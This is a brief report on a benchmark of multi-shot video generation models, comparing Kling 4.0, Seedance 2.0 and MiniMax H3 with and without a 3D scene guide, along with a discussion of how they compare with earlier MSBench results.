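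| Multi-shot cases, out of 100 | Kling 4.0 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the 3D guide** | | | |
| Cuts and continuity | 79.0 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| Events in the scene | 71.0 | 67.1 | 72.7 |
| Overall | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| **With a detailed 3D guide** | | | |
| Cuts and continuity | 79.3 | 83.6 | 78.3 |
| Events in the scene | 74.6 | 80.2 | 72.2 |
| Overall | 77.2 | 81.0 | 76.4 |

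The three models are too close to rank on 50 cases without the guide, but Seedance 2.0 leads when they use it. With the guide, Kling 4.0 gained 3.6 points for events in scenes with cuts, compared with 12.7 points in single takes filmed from outside the action. A guide made from depth maps and labelled objects helped its cuts and continuity more, raising that score to 83.5. Three people rated 500 videos from across the benchmark, and their overall ratings correlated at 0.89 with the judges' scores, so the method seems sound.

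Kwan and colleagues did not include either 3.0 model. Video 3.0 trailed both Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3 on MSBench, while Kling 4.0 is level with those two rivals in their study when none of the models has a guide. This might suggest that Kling caught up between versions, but the comparison is indirect.

However, the two tests differ. Much of Video 3.0's deficit on MSBench came from gradual transitions and a separate measure of faces. ClayBench tests only hard cuts, provides starting images, and includes identity as one of several criteria. Video 3.0 might also have matched its rivals under those conditions.
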